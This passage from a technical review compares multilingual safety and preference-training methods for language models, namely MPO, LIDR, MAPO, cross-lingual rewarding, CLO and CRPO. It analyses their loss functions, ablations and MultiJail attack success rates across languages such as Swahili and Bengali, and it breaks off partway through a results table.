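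### The same margin can come from very different models

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does not fix either score. Suppose a Swahili refusal starts at −1.50 per token and the unsafe answer at −1.55. Both of the following outcomes bring the margin to 1.58:

| | Safe response | Unsafe response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.50 | −1.55 | 0.05 |
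| Outcome A | −0.70 | −2.28 | 1.58 |
| Outcome B | −2.50 | −4.08 | 1.58 |

In outcome A, the refusal has become more likely. In outcome B, the probability of an average refusal token has fallen from about 0.22 to 0.08, but the probability of the unsafe answer has fallen further, so the loss is zero in both cases. However, a model in outcome B rarely writes either response, and could instead produce a different refusal, a different harmful answer or nonsense.

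Methods that train on differences share this weakness. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) describes it in SimPO, whose objective widens the margin without directly controlling either response's probability, so the preferred response can become less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes a related point about IPO, which keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities near the reference model's ratio but doesn't keep each probability near its original value.

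MPO's first term has the same weakness. The retention term addresses it only indirectly, because that term constrains hidden states on English prompts, whereas outcome B concerns Swahili responses. An extra term that rewards the likelihood of the safe response would be more direct, and some other preference methods include one.

### Comparison with IPO and SimPO

MPO combines IPO's squared error with SimPO's per-token score. The resemblance to IPO is easiest to see in the form that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses:

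$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

Replacing the expression in square brackets with the safety margin $m_t$, and ½ with the English margin, gives the first part of MPO's loss.

IPO measures progress from the reference model's preference on the same text, so a language in which the model starts out badly also gets a low final target. MPO uses the reference model only to score the English pair, so a model that starts out badly in Swahili has further to improve but still has the same target.

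The second replacement removes IPO's uniform target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that when one response is only slightly better than the other, IPO still trains toward the full margin and so exaggerates the preference, and that when one is much better, IPO stops early. In MPO, the target for each pair increases with its English margin. This is an improvement if the English margin reflects how clearly the two responses differ in safety. To the extent that it reflects unusual wording in one of the English responses, MPO transfers the effect of that wording to six other languages.

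SimPO uses the same per-token score as MPO, apart from a constant factor, but it never lowers a margin. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives SimPO's gradient, whose multiplier is $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is $\beta$ times the margin, minus $\gamma$. The multiplier shrinks as the margin grows, but it is always above zero.

The table below shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up (+) or down (−). For MPO, the English margin is 1.58 and $\beta$ is 1. For SimPO, $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 1.6, both among the values Zhao and colleagues tried.

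| Current margin | MPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +3.06 | +1.64 |
| 0.80 | +1.56 | +1.00 |
| 1.58 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 2.00 | −0.84 | +0.17 |

The directions in the two columns differ at a margin of 2.00. The sizes are not directly comparable, because the effect of a step also depends on the learning rate and the optimizer.

Widening the margin too far can make a model worse in other ways, which is a reason to penalize it even in safety training, where a stronger preference for refusing a harmful request looks like a good thing. According to *SimPO*, raising the target margin improved the quality of generated text at first but reduced it beyond some point. A squared error at least stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches the target.

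SimPO's target was also lower in these tests. Its loss multiplies the margin by $\beta$ before comparing it with $\gamma$, so the target on the safety-margin scale is $\gamma/\beta$. Zhao and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ values from 1.0 to 1.6, which give targets between 0.4 and 0.8. MPO's target averaged 1.58 in Llama-3.1, about two to four times as high. Some of the difference between the two methods' results could therefore come from MPO's higher target rather than from its use of the English margin to set it.

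### Removing one component at a time

Zhao and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1 with one part of MPO removed or replaced. They measured the average ASR on MultiJail, where lower is better, and the average MT-Bench score for open-ended conversation, where higher is better:

| Version | MultiJail ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 31.91% | 5.17 |
| Full MPO | 5.98% | 5.25 |
| Without the retention term | 4.87% | 4.86 |
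| KL penalty instead of the retention term | 42.06% | 5.32 |
| Without length normalization | 45.13% | 5.41 |

Without the retention term, the model is slightly safer on average but worse at conversation. The safety gain is about 21 of 1,890 responses, but in Swahili the ASR rose from 10.8% to 13.3%.

The drop in conversation quality is larger, and it occurs mostly outside English, even though the retention term uses only English prompts. Without the term, the MT-Bench score fell only from 7.25 to 7.19 in English, but from 5.26 to 4.41 in Japanese, from 5.38 to 4.79 in Arabic and from 4.11 to 3.46 in Bengali. A likely reason is that the languages share most of the model's parameters, so holding the English hidden states in place also limits how far training can distort those of other languages. The first part of the training loss acts directly on the target languages, which would explain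 why their scores fall more without this limit.

The term doesn't freeze English behavior, either. With full MPO, the English ASR fell from 14.6% to 2.2%, even though the English margin enters the loss only as a constant. English seems to have become safer as a side effect of training the other languages.

**Length normalization.** Without the division by length, the ASR was higher than before any training. In Swahili it doubled, from 37.8% to 77.1%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to bias in the margins, because unsafe responses are usually longer than refusals. The gradient suggests a more specific explanation. Here are two versions of one pair, with invented numbers:

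| | Safe response | Unsafe response | Difference between totals | Margin per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 tokens at −0.60 | 120 tokens at −2.20 | 252 | 1.60 |
| Swahili | 40 tokens at −1.55 | 240 tokens at −1.60 | 322 | 0.05 |

Per token, the model barely prefers the safe response in Swahili. But the Swahili text has twice as many tokens, so the difference between its totals is larger than in English. With a loss based on totals, the Swahili margin would be 70 too large, and training would lower it, pushing the model toward the harmful answer. If many real pairs are like this, the method would weaken safety in the languages that need the most tokens. The published results fit this explanation, but testing it would require tracking the totals during training.

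Many preference methods penalize Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep a model's next-token probabilities close to those of the reference model. Zhao and colleagues constrained hidden states instead because earlier work had found that changing these states controls behavior more effectively.

With a KL penalty in place of the retention term, training raised the average ASR from the original model's 31.91% to 42.06%. The researchers attribute this to the penalty holding the model too tightly for the margins to move. That could explain a lack of improvement, but it doesn't explain why the target languages became less safe, since a model that cannot move should stay near its original ASR. English did stay at exactly 14.6%, but Swahili rose from 37.8% to 75.9%. The result also depends on the strength of the penalty,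 so it doesn't show that a KL penalty can't work with MPO.

The two least safe versions in the table have the highest MT-Bench scores, so a high score is not evidence that the safety training worked. It may only mean that the training did not change the model's general ability.

### Why the English margin comes from a frozen model

Zhao and colleagues also tested a version in which the model in training computes the English margin too, so that the target moves as the model learns. They repeated the hyperparameter search for this version. The average MultiJail ASR was worse in all three models:

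| Model | Untrained | Frozen English margin | Moving English margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 6.0% | 64.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.0% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 30.3% | 35.1% |

In Llama-3.1, the Swahili attack success rate (ASR) was 84.13%, compared with 10.79% for normal MPO. The ASR in English, the reference language, rose from 14.6% before training to 56.5%.

The gradient explains how this can happen. When both margins depend on the parameters, the gradient for $\beta = 1$ becomes

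$$2\,\big(m_t - m_{\text{en}}\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta m_t - \nabla_\theta m_{\text{en}}\big)$$

With Swahili at 0.05 and English at 1.58, a training step now raises the Swahili margin and lowers the English one. Both changes reduce the difference, and the loss is zero whenever the margins are equal, whether both are 1.58, 0.5, 0 or −1. Zhao and colleagues warn that the two margins can collapse toward zero in this way, and that the direction of the updates can become unstable because both margins keep changing.

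Adding target languages pulls the English margin down harder. Each English pair is the target for six translations, so all six pull the English margin down, while each translation's margin gets only one pull upward. In a simplified model where every margin moves independently and equally easily, the margins would meet at their average. For the six languages with published Llama-3.1 margins, that average is 0.49, less than a third of the English starting value. At that point the loss is zero, so nothing raises the margins again.

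In a real model, the margins do not move independently, because the languages share parameters. A moving target does not always cause a collapse, since Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 still ended up safer than before training. It is not clear why only Llama-3.1 failed so badly.

Qin and colleagues found a similar danger in a different method, in which a "teacher" copy of the model is given the English version of a harmful query and a "student" copy learns to give the same answer without it. They compared a frozen teacher with one that absorbed a small fraction of the student's parameters after each update. In Qwen3-8B, the average MultiJail ASR was 10.0% with a frozen teacher, 12.0% with a fraction of 0.01 and 14.7% with 0.02. At 0.05 it reached 35.5%, above the untrained model's 21.7%, and accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 66.8% to 58.5%. On a second set of harmful prompts, the two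 smaller fractions did slightly better than the frozen teacher, so updating the teacher slightly is not always harmful. But as the teacher absorbs more from the student, it loses more of the original English behavior that the student is supposed to learn.

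## Language-imbalance-driven rewarding: the weaker language supplies the rejected response

MPO takes its unsafe responses from an existing dataset. An earlier paper, *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), gets both the preferred and the rejected response from the model itself. It starts from the observation that a model usually answers the same question better in English than in, say, German. The English answer can therefore serve as the preferred response and the German one as the rejected response, without anyone having to judge them.

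Language-imbalance-driven rewarding (LIDR) was developed for general helpfulness and arithmetic. It uses the gap between a model's languages as a training signal. MPO later used this gap for safety, but in a different way.

### One round of training

LIDR needs a model that can already follow instructions, and a set of prompts in English and several other languages. In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Alpagasus, a collection of general instructions, and used Google Translate to produce Spanish, French, German and Russian versions. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One round works as follows:

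1. The model answers every prompt in every language.
2. It translates its English answer into each of the other languages. For each prompt, it also translates one answer from a randomly chosen other language into English.
3. In each pair, the answer that began in English becomes the preferred response, and the answer that began in the other language becomes the dispreferred one.
4. The model trains on these pairs once.
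5. The trained model begins the next round by answering the prompts again.

Because of the translations, both responses in a pair are in the language of the prompt. Let $y^{\text{en}}$ be the answer the model wrote in English, $y^{t}$ its answer in another language $t$, and let an arrow stand for translation. The rule for English prompts is

$$y^{\text{en}} \succ y^{t \to \text{en}}$$

and the rule for prompts in language $t$ is

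$$y^{\text{en} \to t} \succ y^{t}$$

For a German question, the model learns to prefer a German translation of its English answer over the answer it wrote directly in German. For the same question in English, it learns to prefer its English answer over an English translation of its German one.

The loss adds a likelihood term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LIDR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

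Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ in the DPO part to 0.1 and $\alpha$ to 1. Each round uses the model from the start of that round as the reference, so over several rounds a model can drift further from its original state than it could with a single fixed reference.

With both DPO and MPO, the gap in likelihood between two responses can grow while both become less likely. The likelihood term addresses this by raising the loss when the preferred response becomes less likely. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which Yang and colleagues cite for the term, reported the problem on grade-school math, where the log-probability of the preferred responses fell during plain DPO training.

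The likelihood term protects short responses more than long ones, because it averages over tokens while the DPO loss sums over them. At the start of a round, the DPO gradient gives each token of the preferred response a weight of $\beta/2$, or 0.05. The likelihood term gives each token a weight of $1/|y_w|$, which is also 0.05 for a 20-token refusal but 0.005 for a 200-token answer.

### How often the labels are right

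LIDR assumes that the model answers better in English and that translation preserves this advantage. Yang and colleagues tested both assumptions on Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4 as the judge and 100 examples per language. In the table below, label accuracy is the share of pairs in which GPT-4 favored the response that LIDR labels as preferred.

| Language | Score of the model's own answer (0–10) | Score of the answer translated from English | Label accuracy |
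|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 0.57 |
| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 | 0.57 |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 0.60 |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 0.74 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 0.79 |

On English prompts, the original answers scored 9.60 and the answers translated into English scored 8.03, with a label accuracy of 0.72.

The labels are most reliable in the languages where the model is weakest. In Spanish and Italian they are not much better than random, and with only 100 pairs, a result of 57 could be chance. The very low Japanese and Russian scores are partly due to answers in the wrong language, so some of those pairs mainly train the model to answer in the right language.

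In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) criticize both assumptions. Some English answers are poor, and using one as the standard misdirects training in every other language. Self-translation can also add errors. They instead have the model write 30 English answers and use the one that agrees best with the others as the standard.

### Results over two rounds

X-AlpacaEval is a multilingual test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

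| Version | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.90 | 18.08 | 14.18 | 8.65 | 7.81 | 14.72 |
| LIDR, one round | 30.11 | 21.82 | 17.51 | 16.87 | 18.01 | 20.86 |
| LIDR, two rounds | 34.09 | 21.21 | 20.34 | 16.02 | 19.25 | 22.18 |
| Imitation only | 21.88 | 18.98 | 18.15 | 16.68 | 15.90 | 18.32 |

For the last row, Yang and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own translated English answers, without dispreferred responses. LIDR was 2.5 points better on average after one round, but about two thirds of that lead came from English. In German the two methods were nearly equal, and in French imitation was slightly better. Training against dispreferred responses therefore seems to help English most, although the two methods also differed in learning rate and number of passes over the data.

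The second round added only 1.3 points on average, and the Spanish and German scores slipped. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average rose from 19.84 to 31.00 in the first round and to 32.00 in the second, so the slowdown doesn't depend on the judge.

Yang and colleagues expect the gains to level off as the other languages catch up with English, because the labels then become less reliable. Label accuracy did fall after the first round in the languages where it had been high, except English. But the other languages didn't catch up in win rate, because English kept improving too. Its lead over the average of the other four was 12.7 points before training, 11.6 after one round and 14.9 after two.

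*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), a follow-up by LIDR's lead author, reran the method on a different version of Llama-3-8B, and most languages got worse in the second round. It also calls LIDR's signal relatively coarse, because a pair gets the same label whether the English-derived answer is slightly better or far better.

The arithmetic results are stronger. On MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in each language, average accuracy in the five training languages rose from 51.5% to 63.2% over two rounds. Spanish rose from 45.6% to 64.0% and English from 70.0% to 72.0%. However, the researchers kept only the problems that the model had solved in English, so they knew the preferred answer was right before translating it, which they could not know for open-ended prompts.

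Progress was slow in Bengali and Swahili, two of the languages where safety is weakest. In a separate run on Bengali, Swahili and Thai, judged by GPT-4o, two rounds raised the Thai win rate from 2.79% to 28.07%, but Bengali rose only from 1.05% to 4.49% and Swahili from 1.01% to 2.07%. When Google Translate replaced self-translation, Bengali reached 5.99% and Swahili 3.45%. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the model's pretraining, which they say later training cannot fully make up for.

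### A direction but no target

LIDR and MPO both rely on the model being better in English, but they use this in different ways:

| | LIDR | MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | The language the answer began in | An existing safety dataset |
| Goal for each pair | Favor the preferred response, without a fixed limit | Reach the English margin divided by $\beta$ |
| Role of English | Trains on its own pairs and changes every round | Supplies a target from a frozen model |
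| Dispreferred response | The model's own answer in the weaker language | An unsafe answer from the dataset |

Suppose the model becomes as good in German as in English. In MPO, the German margin reaches its target and the training signal goes to zero. In LIDR, training continues even though the labels no longer reflect quality. The preferred German response is always a translation and the preferred English response never is, so the model can keep lowering the loss by learning to recognize translated text.

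LIDR does have the advantage that its dispreferred responses are answers the model actually gives. MPO makes a harmful answer from a dataset less likely, even if the model would never have written it. LIDR also needs no collection of harmful answers, only prompts in several languages.

### What the labels would mean for harmful prompts

A model's English answers may be more helpful on average, but a safety label has to be right for the individual prompt. If LIDR ran on harmful prompts, each prompt would produce one of four kinds of pair in the target language:

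| English answer | Target-language answer | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Fails to refuse | Refusing, as intended |
| Refuses | Refuses | One style of refusal over another |
| Fails to refuse | Refuses | Not refusing |
| Fails to refuse | Fails to refuse | One bad answer over another |

Published attack success rates (ASRs) give some idea of how common these pairs would be. The target language's ASR covers the prompts where only that language fails and the prompts where both fail. The English ASR covers the prompts where only English fails and, again, those where both fail. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared failures:

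$$\text{correct labels} - \text{reversed labels} = \text{ASR}_t - \text{ASR}_{\text{en}}$$

The share of prompts with two refusals must also be at least 100% minus the sum of the two ASRs. The table applies this bound to Zhao and colleagues' MultiJail results for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, whose English ASR is 14.6%. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Language | ASR | Correct minus reversed labels | Pairs with two refusals |
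|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.2 points | At least 69% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 5.7 points | At least 65% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 23.2 points | At least 48% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 34.9 points | At least 36% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 37.8 points | At least 33% |

If refusals remain refusals after translation, most Arabic pairs would contain two refusals, and correct labels would barely outnumber reversed ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese has a lower attack success rate than English (10.2% against 12.7%), so reversed labels would outnumber correct ones by 2.5 percentage points. The premise that the weaker language supplies the worse response holds best in Korean, Bengali and Swahili, but the model's translations are likely to be poor for Bengali and Swahili.

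Training on pairs in which both responses are refusals can make a model much less safe. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had models write two responses to each of a set of unsafe English prompts, then trained them with plain DPO to prefer the better one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on prompts outside the training set.

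This happens because the two responses are alike and produce similar hidden states. Training that makes one refusal less likely therefore tends to make the other less likely too, and the lost probability goes to other responses. In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer the answer "No" to "Never", and this often made "Yes" much more likely.

Adding a likelihood term like LIDR's prevented the drop in refusals. Refusal rates rose further when the researchers instead removed the similar pairs, keeping only the 5% whose hidden states differed most. Training only on pairs with two non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate. LIDR's pairs are somewhat different because one response is a translation, but two refusals of the same request would probably still be very similar.

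A judge could remove most of the bad pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent family of language models, used another model to score each response in its safety data from 1 to 5. It kept a pair only if the better response scored above 3 and the two scores differed by at least 1. A rule like this would discard most LIDR pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers, and the scores would also reveal reversed labels. But LIDR would then depend on an outside judge that works well in Swahili or Bengali, and much of LIDR's appeal was that it avoided outside labels.

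The same developers also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. That rule would work badly for LIDR because it would remove many of the most useful pairs, which contain a short refusal and a long harmful answer.

### The test on safety data

Zhao and colleagues tested LIDR and an older method, MAPO, as sources of safety data for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model twice on each method's preference pairs, once with that method's usual loss and once with the MPO loss.

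She, Zou and colleagues (2024) designed *MAPO* for math. The model answers the same question several times in, for example, Swahili and once in English. A separate translation model then calculates the probability of the English answer as a translation of each Swahili answer. In each pair of Swahili answers, the one that gives the English answer the higher probability becomes the preferred response, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO. On MSVAMP, a math test in ten languages, this raised the average accuracy of MathOctopus-7B from 41.2% to 57.4%. Accuracy in English rose from 46.4% to 58.4%, although the pairs contained no English.

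In MAPO, both responses are the model's own writing in the target language, so the model can't lower the loss by favoring translated text. MAPO still copies English mistakes, because if the English answer is harmful, the most similar Swahili answer becomes the preferred one. The method also needs at least one refusal among the sampled answers. Qwen2.5-7B fails on 98.1% of MultiJail's Swahili prompts, so even ten independent samples would include a refusal only about 17% of the time.

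These are the ASRs on MultiJail, in percent:

| Language | Untrained model | LIDR data, DPO plus likelihood | LIDR data, MPO | MAPO data, DPO | MAPO data, MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.60 | 1.90 | 2.22 | 5.40 | 2.46 |
| Chinese | 20.32 | 6.03 | 2.86 | 3.49 | 1.59 |
| Korean | 52.38 | 18.10 | 1.90 | 15.87 | 3.17 |
| Arabic | 16.83 | 19.37 | 6.67 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Bengali | 49.52 | 80.00 | 8.89 | 27.71 | 9.52 |
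| Swahili | 37.78 | 81.27 | 11.12 | 42.86 | 8.25 |
| Average | 31.91 | 34.45 | 5.61 | 16.42 | 4.69 |

Training on the LIDR data with its usual loss made the model much safer in English, Chinese and Korean, slightly less safe in Arabic, and far less safe in Bengali and Swahili. The average rose above the untrained model's. With the MPO loss, the same data lowered the average to 5.61%, close to the 5.98% that MPO reached with Google Translate data.

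MPO's result hardly depends on the source of the preference pairs, while DPO's varies widely. Plain DPO averaged 14.65% with the Google Translate pairs, better than with either of the other two data sources.

The test may not be a fair trial of LIDR. Zhao and colleagues describe LIDR as having the model translate English preference pairs into other languages, but in the original procedure the rejected response is the model's own answer in the weaker language. If both responses were translated from English, the experiment tested the model's translations rather than the language imbalance. Their description also omits the repeated rounds of training.

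Their use of the MPO loss, which needs each pair in both English and the target language, suggests that they did run this simpler version. Translated English pairs would meet that requirement for every language. Original LIDR data would meet it for only one language per prompt, because the model translates just one of its non-English answers into English.

If so, reversed labels and pairs with two refusals probably don't explain the failures in Bengali and Swahili, since ordinary English safety pairs already contrast a safe response with an unsafe one. Poor translations are a more likely cause. The likelihood term trains the model to reproduce the preferred response word for word, including any mistakes in its own Bengali or Swahili. MPO has no such term. Because the ASR also counts invalid responses, a model that learned to write broken Swahili would score badly even if it gave no harmful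 answers.

A likelihood term does not always have this effect. ORPO, another preference method with one, reached 18.73% in Bengali and 21.27% in Swahili on the Google Translate pairs. The damage may come from combining the term with bad translations. Running plain DPO on the same LIDR pairs would test this, as would counting harmful and invalid responses separately.

Later safety work still has a model teach itself from English, but without preference pairs. Qin and colleagues' teacher-and-student method has no rejected response, so training never treats one refusal as worse than another. But if the teacher answers a harmful request despite seeing it in English, the student learns to answer it too.

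## Other ways to carry English preferences into other languages

LIDR takes only a label from English. Four other methods also treat English as the standard, but they take a different kind of signal from it:

| Method | What English supplies | What training compares | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit cross-lingual rewarding | A score for each response | The best and worst of ten responses in the target language | Helpfulness |
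| Cross-lingual optimization (CLO) | A response that should rank below its own translation | The same answer in two languages | Helpfulness |
| Cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO) | Two of the four places in a ranking | Good and bad answers in both languages | Helpfulness |
| Spatial margin gap optimization (SMO) | A distance | Hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts | Safety |

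Only SMO's developers tested their method on harmful requests. For the other three, any benefit for safety is an inference from how they work.

### Scoring responses under the English prompt

DPO's reward depends on the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, so anyone who has both models can compute it for a new response. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* uses the reward from a model trained on English preferences to score responses in other languages.

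One round of training works as follows:

1. The model writes ten responses to each prompt in each language.
2. To score a German response, the researchers replace the German prompt with its English version, plus an instruction to answer in German.
3. The two models score each response under this English prompt.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair for the original German prompt.
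5. The model trains on the pairs with the same loss as LIDR, which is DPO plus a likelihood term.

The score is

$$R(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x')\big] - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $x'$ is the English prompt with the added instruction, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\alpha$ sets the length penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and two responses are equally long. The first has a log-probability of −180 under the trained model and −200 under the reference model, which gives 2.0 before the penalty. The second has −150 and −155, which gives 0.5. The first response scores higher even though it is much less likely under the trained model, because English preference training raised its log-probability more.

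Zhao and colleagues found that a margin based on DPO's reward did not track safety across languages. That problem matters less here, because the method only has to rank ten responses to one prompt, so its scores need not be comparable between German and Russian. The researchers also had the right reference model, because they started from Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO, whose developers also released the version from before DPO.

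**Label accuracy.** The researchers compared this score with three alternatives. They asked GPT-4o to judge 100 pairs per language and counted how often it agreed with the label:

| Source of the score | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original response | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Prompt and response in the target language | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
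| English prompt, response translated into English | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Separate reward model trained on human votes | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The averages include English, where the first three scores are identical. Without English, the averages are 0.65, 0.56, 0.47 and 0.62. Translating the response therefore removes nearly all the useful signal. The researchers suspect that the model's translations distort the responses. The small lead over the separate reward model could be due to chance.

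These labels are about as accurate as LIDR's, which averaged 0.67 in the same five languages with a different model and judge, so better labels are probably not the main reason for the method's better results. Another possible reason is that, unlike in LIDR, neither response is a translation.

**Results.** The training set had 3,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, in five languages. The table shows percentage win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on X-AlpacaEval. The last row shows the better of the two rounds from a rerun of LIDR on the same starting model.

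| Version | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.35 | 12.41 | 13.82 | 11.87 | 13.09 | 13.71 |
| One round | 26.40 | 19.49 | 22.50 | 19.69 | 21.20 | 21.86 |
| Two rounds | 31.38 | 23.37 | 25.76 | 26.27 | 25.35 | 26.43 |
| LIDR | 20.97 | 16.69 | 16.60 | 15.22 | 15.54 | 17.00 |

The method also beat LIDR from LIDR's own starting point, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an average of 27.24% against 22.18% after two rounds.

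Part of the gain comes from longer answers, which judges tend to favor. A length-controlled win rate corrects for this, and by that measure the average rose from 12.27% to 18.24%, about half the gain in the plain win rate. In the second round, the researchers kept the original pre-DPO model as the reference for scoring. When they used the model from the previous round instead, the length-controlled average fell to 16.74%. MPO also did better with a fixed standard, although in this method only the reference model stays fixed, and the model in the numerator changes every round.

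In a separate run with Thai, Bengali and Swahili, the gains varied widely. Each cell gives the plain win rate, then the length-controlled one:

| Version | English | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.35, 17.24 | 14.17, 10.29 | 4.35, 2.95 | 3.43, 2.61 |
| Two rounds | 32.06, 17.68 | 29.55, 23.19 | 14.09, 7.85 | 6.28, 3.21 |

Thai and Bengali improved on both measures. Swahili gained less than 3 points, and only 0.6 after the length correction. An English score can pick the best of ten Swahili responses, but if all ten are poor, the model has little to learn from.

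The method could suit safety training well because models recognize harmful requests more reliably in English. Scoring a Swahili refusal under the English prompt could give it a high score even when the model rarely refuses the Swahili prompt. However, the English preference data would have to reward refusals, and UltraFeedback mostly concerns the general quality of answers.

The length penalty would also need to change. The researchers choose $\alpha$ for each language so that preferred and dispreferred responses have about the same average length. In correctly labeled safety pairs, the preferred response is often a short refusal and the dispreferred one a long harmful answer, so forcing the lengths to match would mislabel some pairs.

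The method also makes a pair from every prompt, even when all ten responses are refusals. Razin and colleagues found that such pairs can make a model less safe, but the likelihood term should limit this risk.

### Ranking responses in two languages

*Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the more basic problem that a model trained mostly on English may understand a Swahili question but answer it in English. Its method, CLO, translates an English prompt and response into the target language, then trains the model to prefer the response in the same language as the prompt over the one in the other language.

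Write $\rho(y \mid x)$ for the model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's, now with the prompt shown. For target language $t$, the two comparisons are

$$z_t = \beta\,[\log \rho(y_t \mid x_t) - \log \rho(y_{\text{en}} \mid x_t)]$$

$$z_{\text{en}} = \beta\,[\log \rho(y_{\text{en}} \mid x_{\text{en}}) - \log \rho(y_t \mid x_{\text{en}})]$$

and the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLO}} = -\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t) - (1-\lambda)\,\big[\log \sigma(z_t) + \log \sigma(z_{\text{en}})\big]$$

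The first term trains the model to imitate the translated response. The other two are DPO losses that compare a response with its translation. Because both versions have the same content, these comparisons teach the model which language to use, and it has to learn answer quality from the imitation term. On safety data, the DPO losses would compare a refusal with its translation, and no pair would include an unsafe response.

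The researchers used 6,400 examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and translated them with M2M100, a fairly small translation model. They trained five base models, each on one target language at a time. By default, they updated only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. Training only these layers worked in Chinese and Korean but not in Swahili, where Llama-2-7B trained in full won about 70% of comparisons with the attention-only version.

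Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, extend the idea to answers of different quality. Two of them also worked on CLO. Their method, CRPO, shows the model a prompt in the target language with four responses, a good and a bad one in each language, and ranks them:

1. the good response in the target language
2. the good response in English
3. the bad response in the target language
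4. the bad response in English

A good answer in the wrong language thus ranks above a bad one in the right language. The loss covers all six pairs that the four responses can form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRPO}} = -(1-\alpha)\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \alpha \sum_{i<j} \Delta_{ij}\, \log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Here $y_1$ is the top-ranked response, $s_i = \beta \log \rho(y_i \mid x)$, and $\alpha$ balances imitation against ranking. Each term in the sum is an ordinary DPO loss multiplied by a weight. In the main experiments, the weight is

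$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \left( \frac{1}{\log(1+d)} - \frac{1}{\log(2+d)} \right)$$

where $d$ is how many places apart the model currently ranks the two responses. $G$ is a fixed value for each response: 9, 7, 5 and 4, from best to worst. The researchers chose these values so that differences in quality would count for more than differences in language. The values differ by 4 between the good and bad responses in the target language, but only by 2 between the good responses in the two languages.

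The second factor can reverse this. The table gives the weights, calculated from the formula with base-2 logarithms, for a model that already has the four responses in the right order:

| Pair | Difference in $G$ | Places apart | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good target, good English | 2 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Good English, bad target | 2 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Good target, bad target | 4 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Good English, bad English | 3 | 2 | 0.39 |
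| Bad target, bad English | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Good target, bad English | 5 | 3 | 0.35 |

The language-only comparison now has a larger weight than either quality-only comparison. The values also mattered less than one would expect from the argument for them. In Llama-3-8B, a version that ranked every target-language response above every English one did slightly worse in four languages but better in Swahili, where its win rate was 67.1% against 62.2%.

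The researchers took 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, translated them with GPT-5, and trained on 90% of them. They also reran CLO and tested a version of DPO that compared responses only within each language. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a GPT judge preferred Llama-3-8B trained with each method to the same model trained only by imitation. A score below 50 means the method produced worse answers than imitation alone.

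| Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
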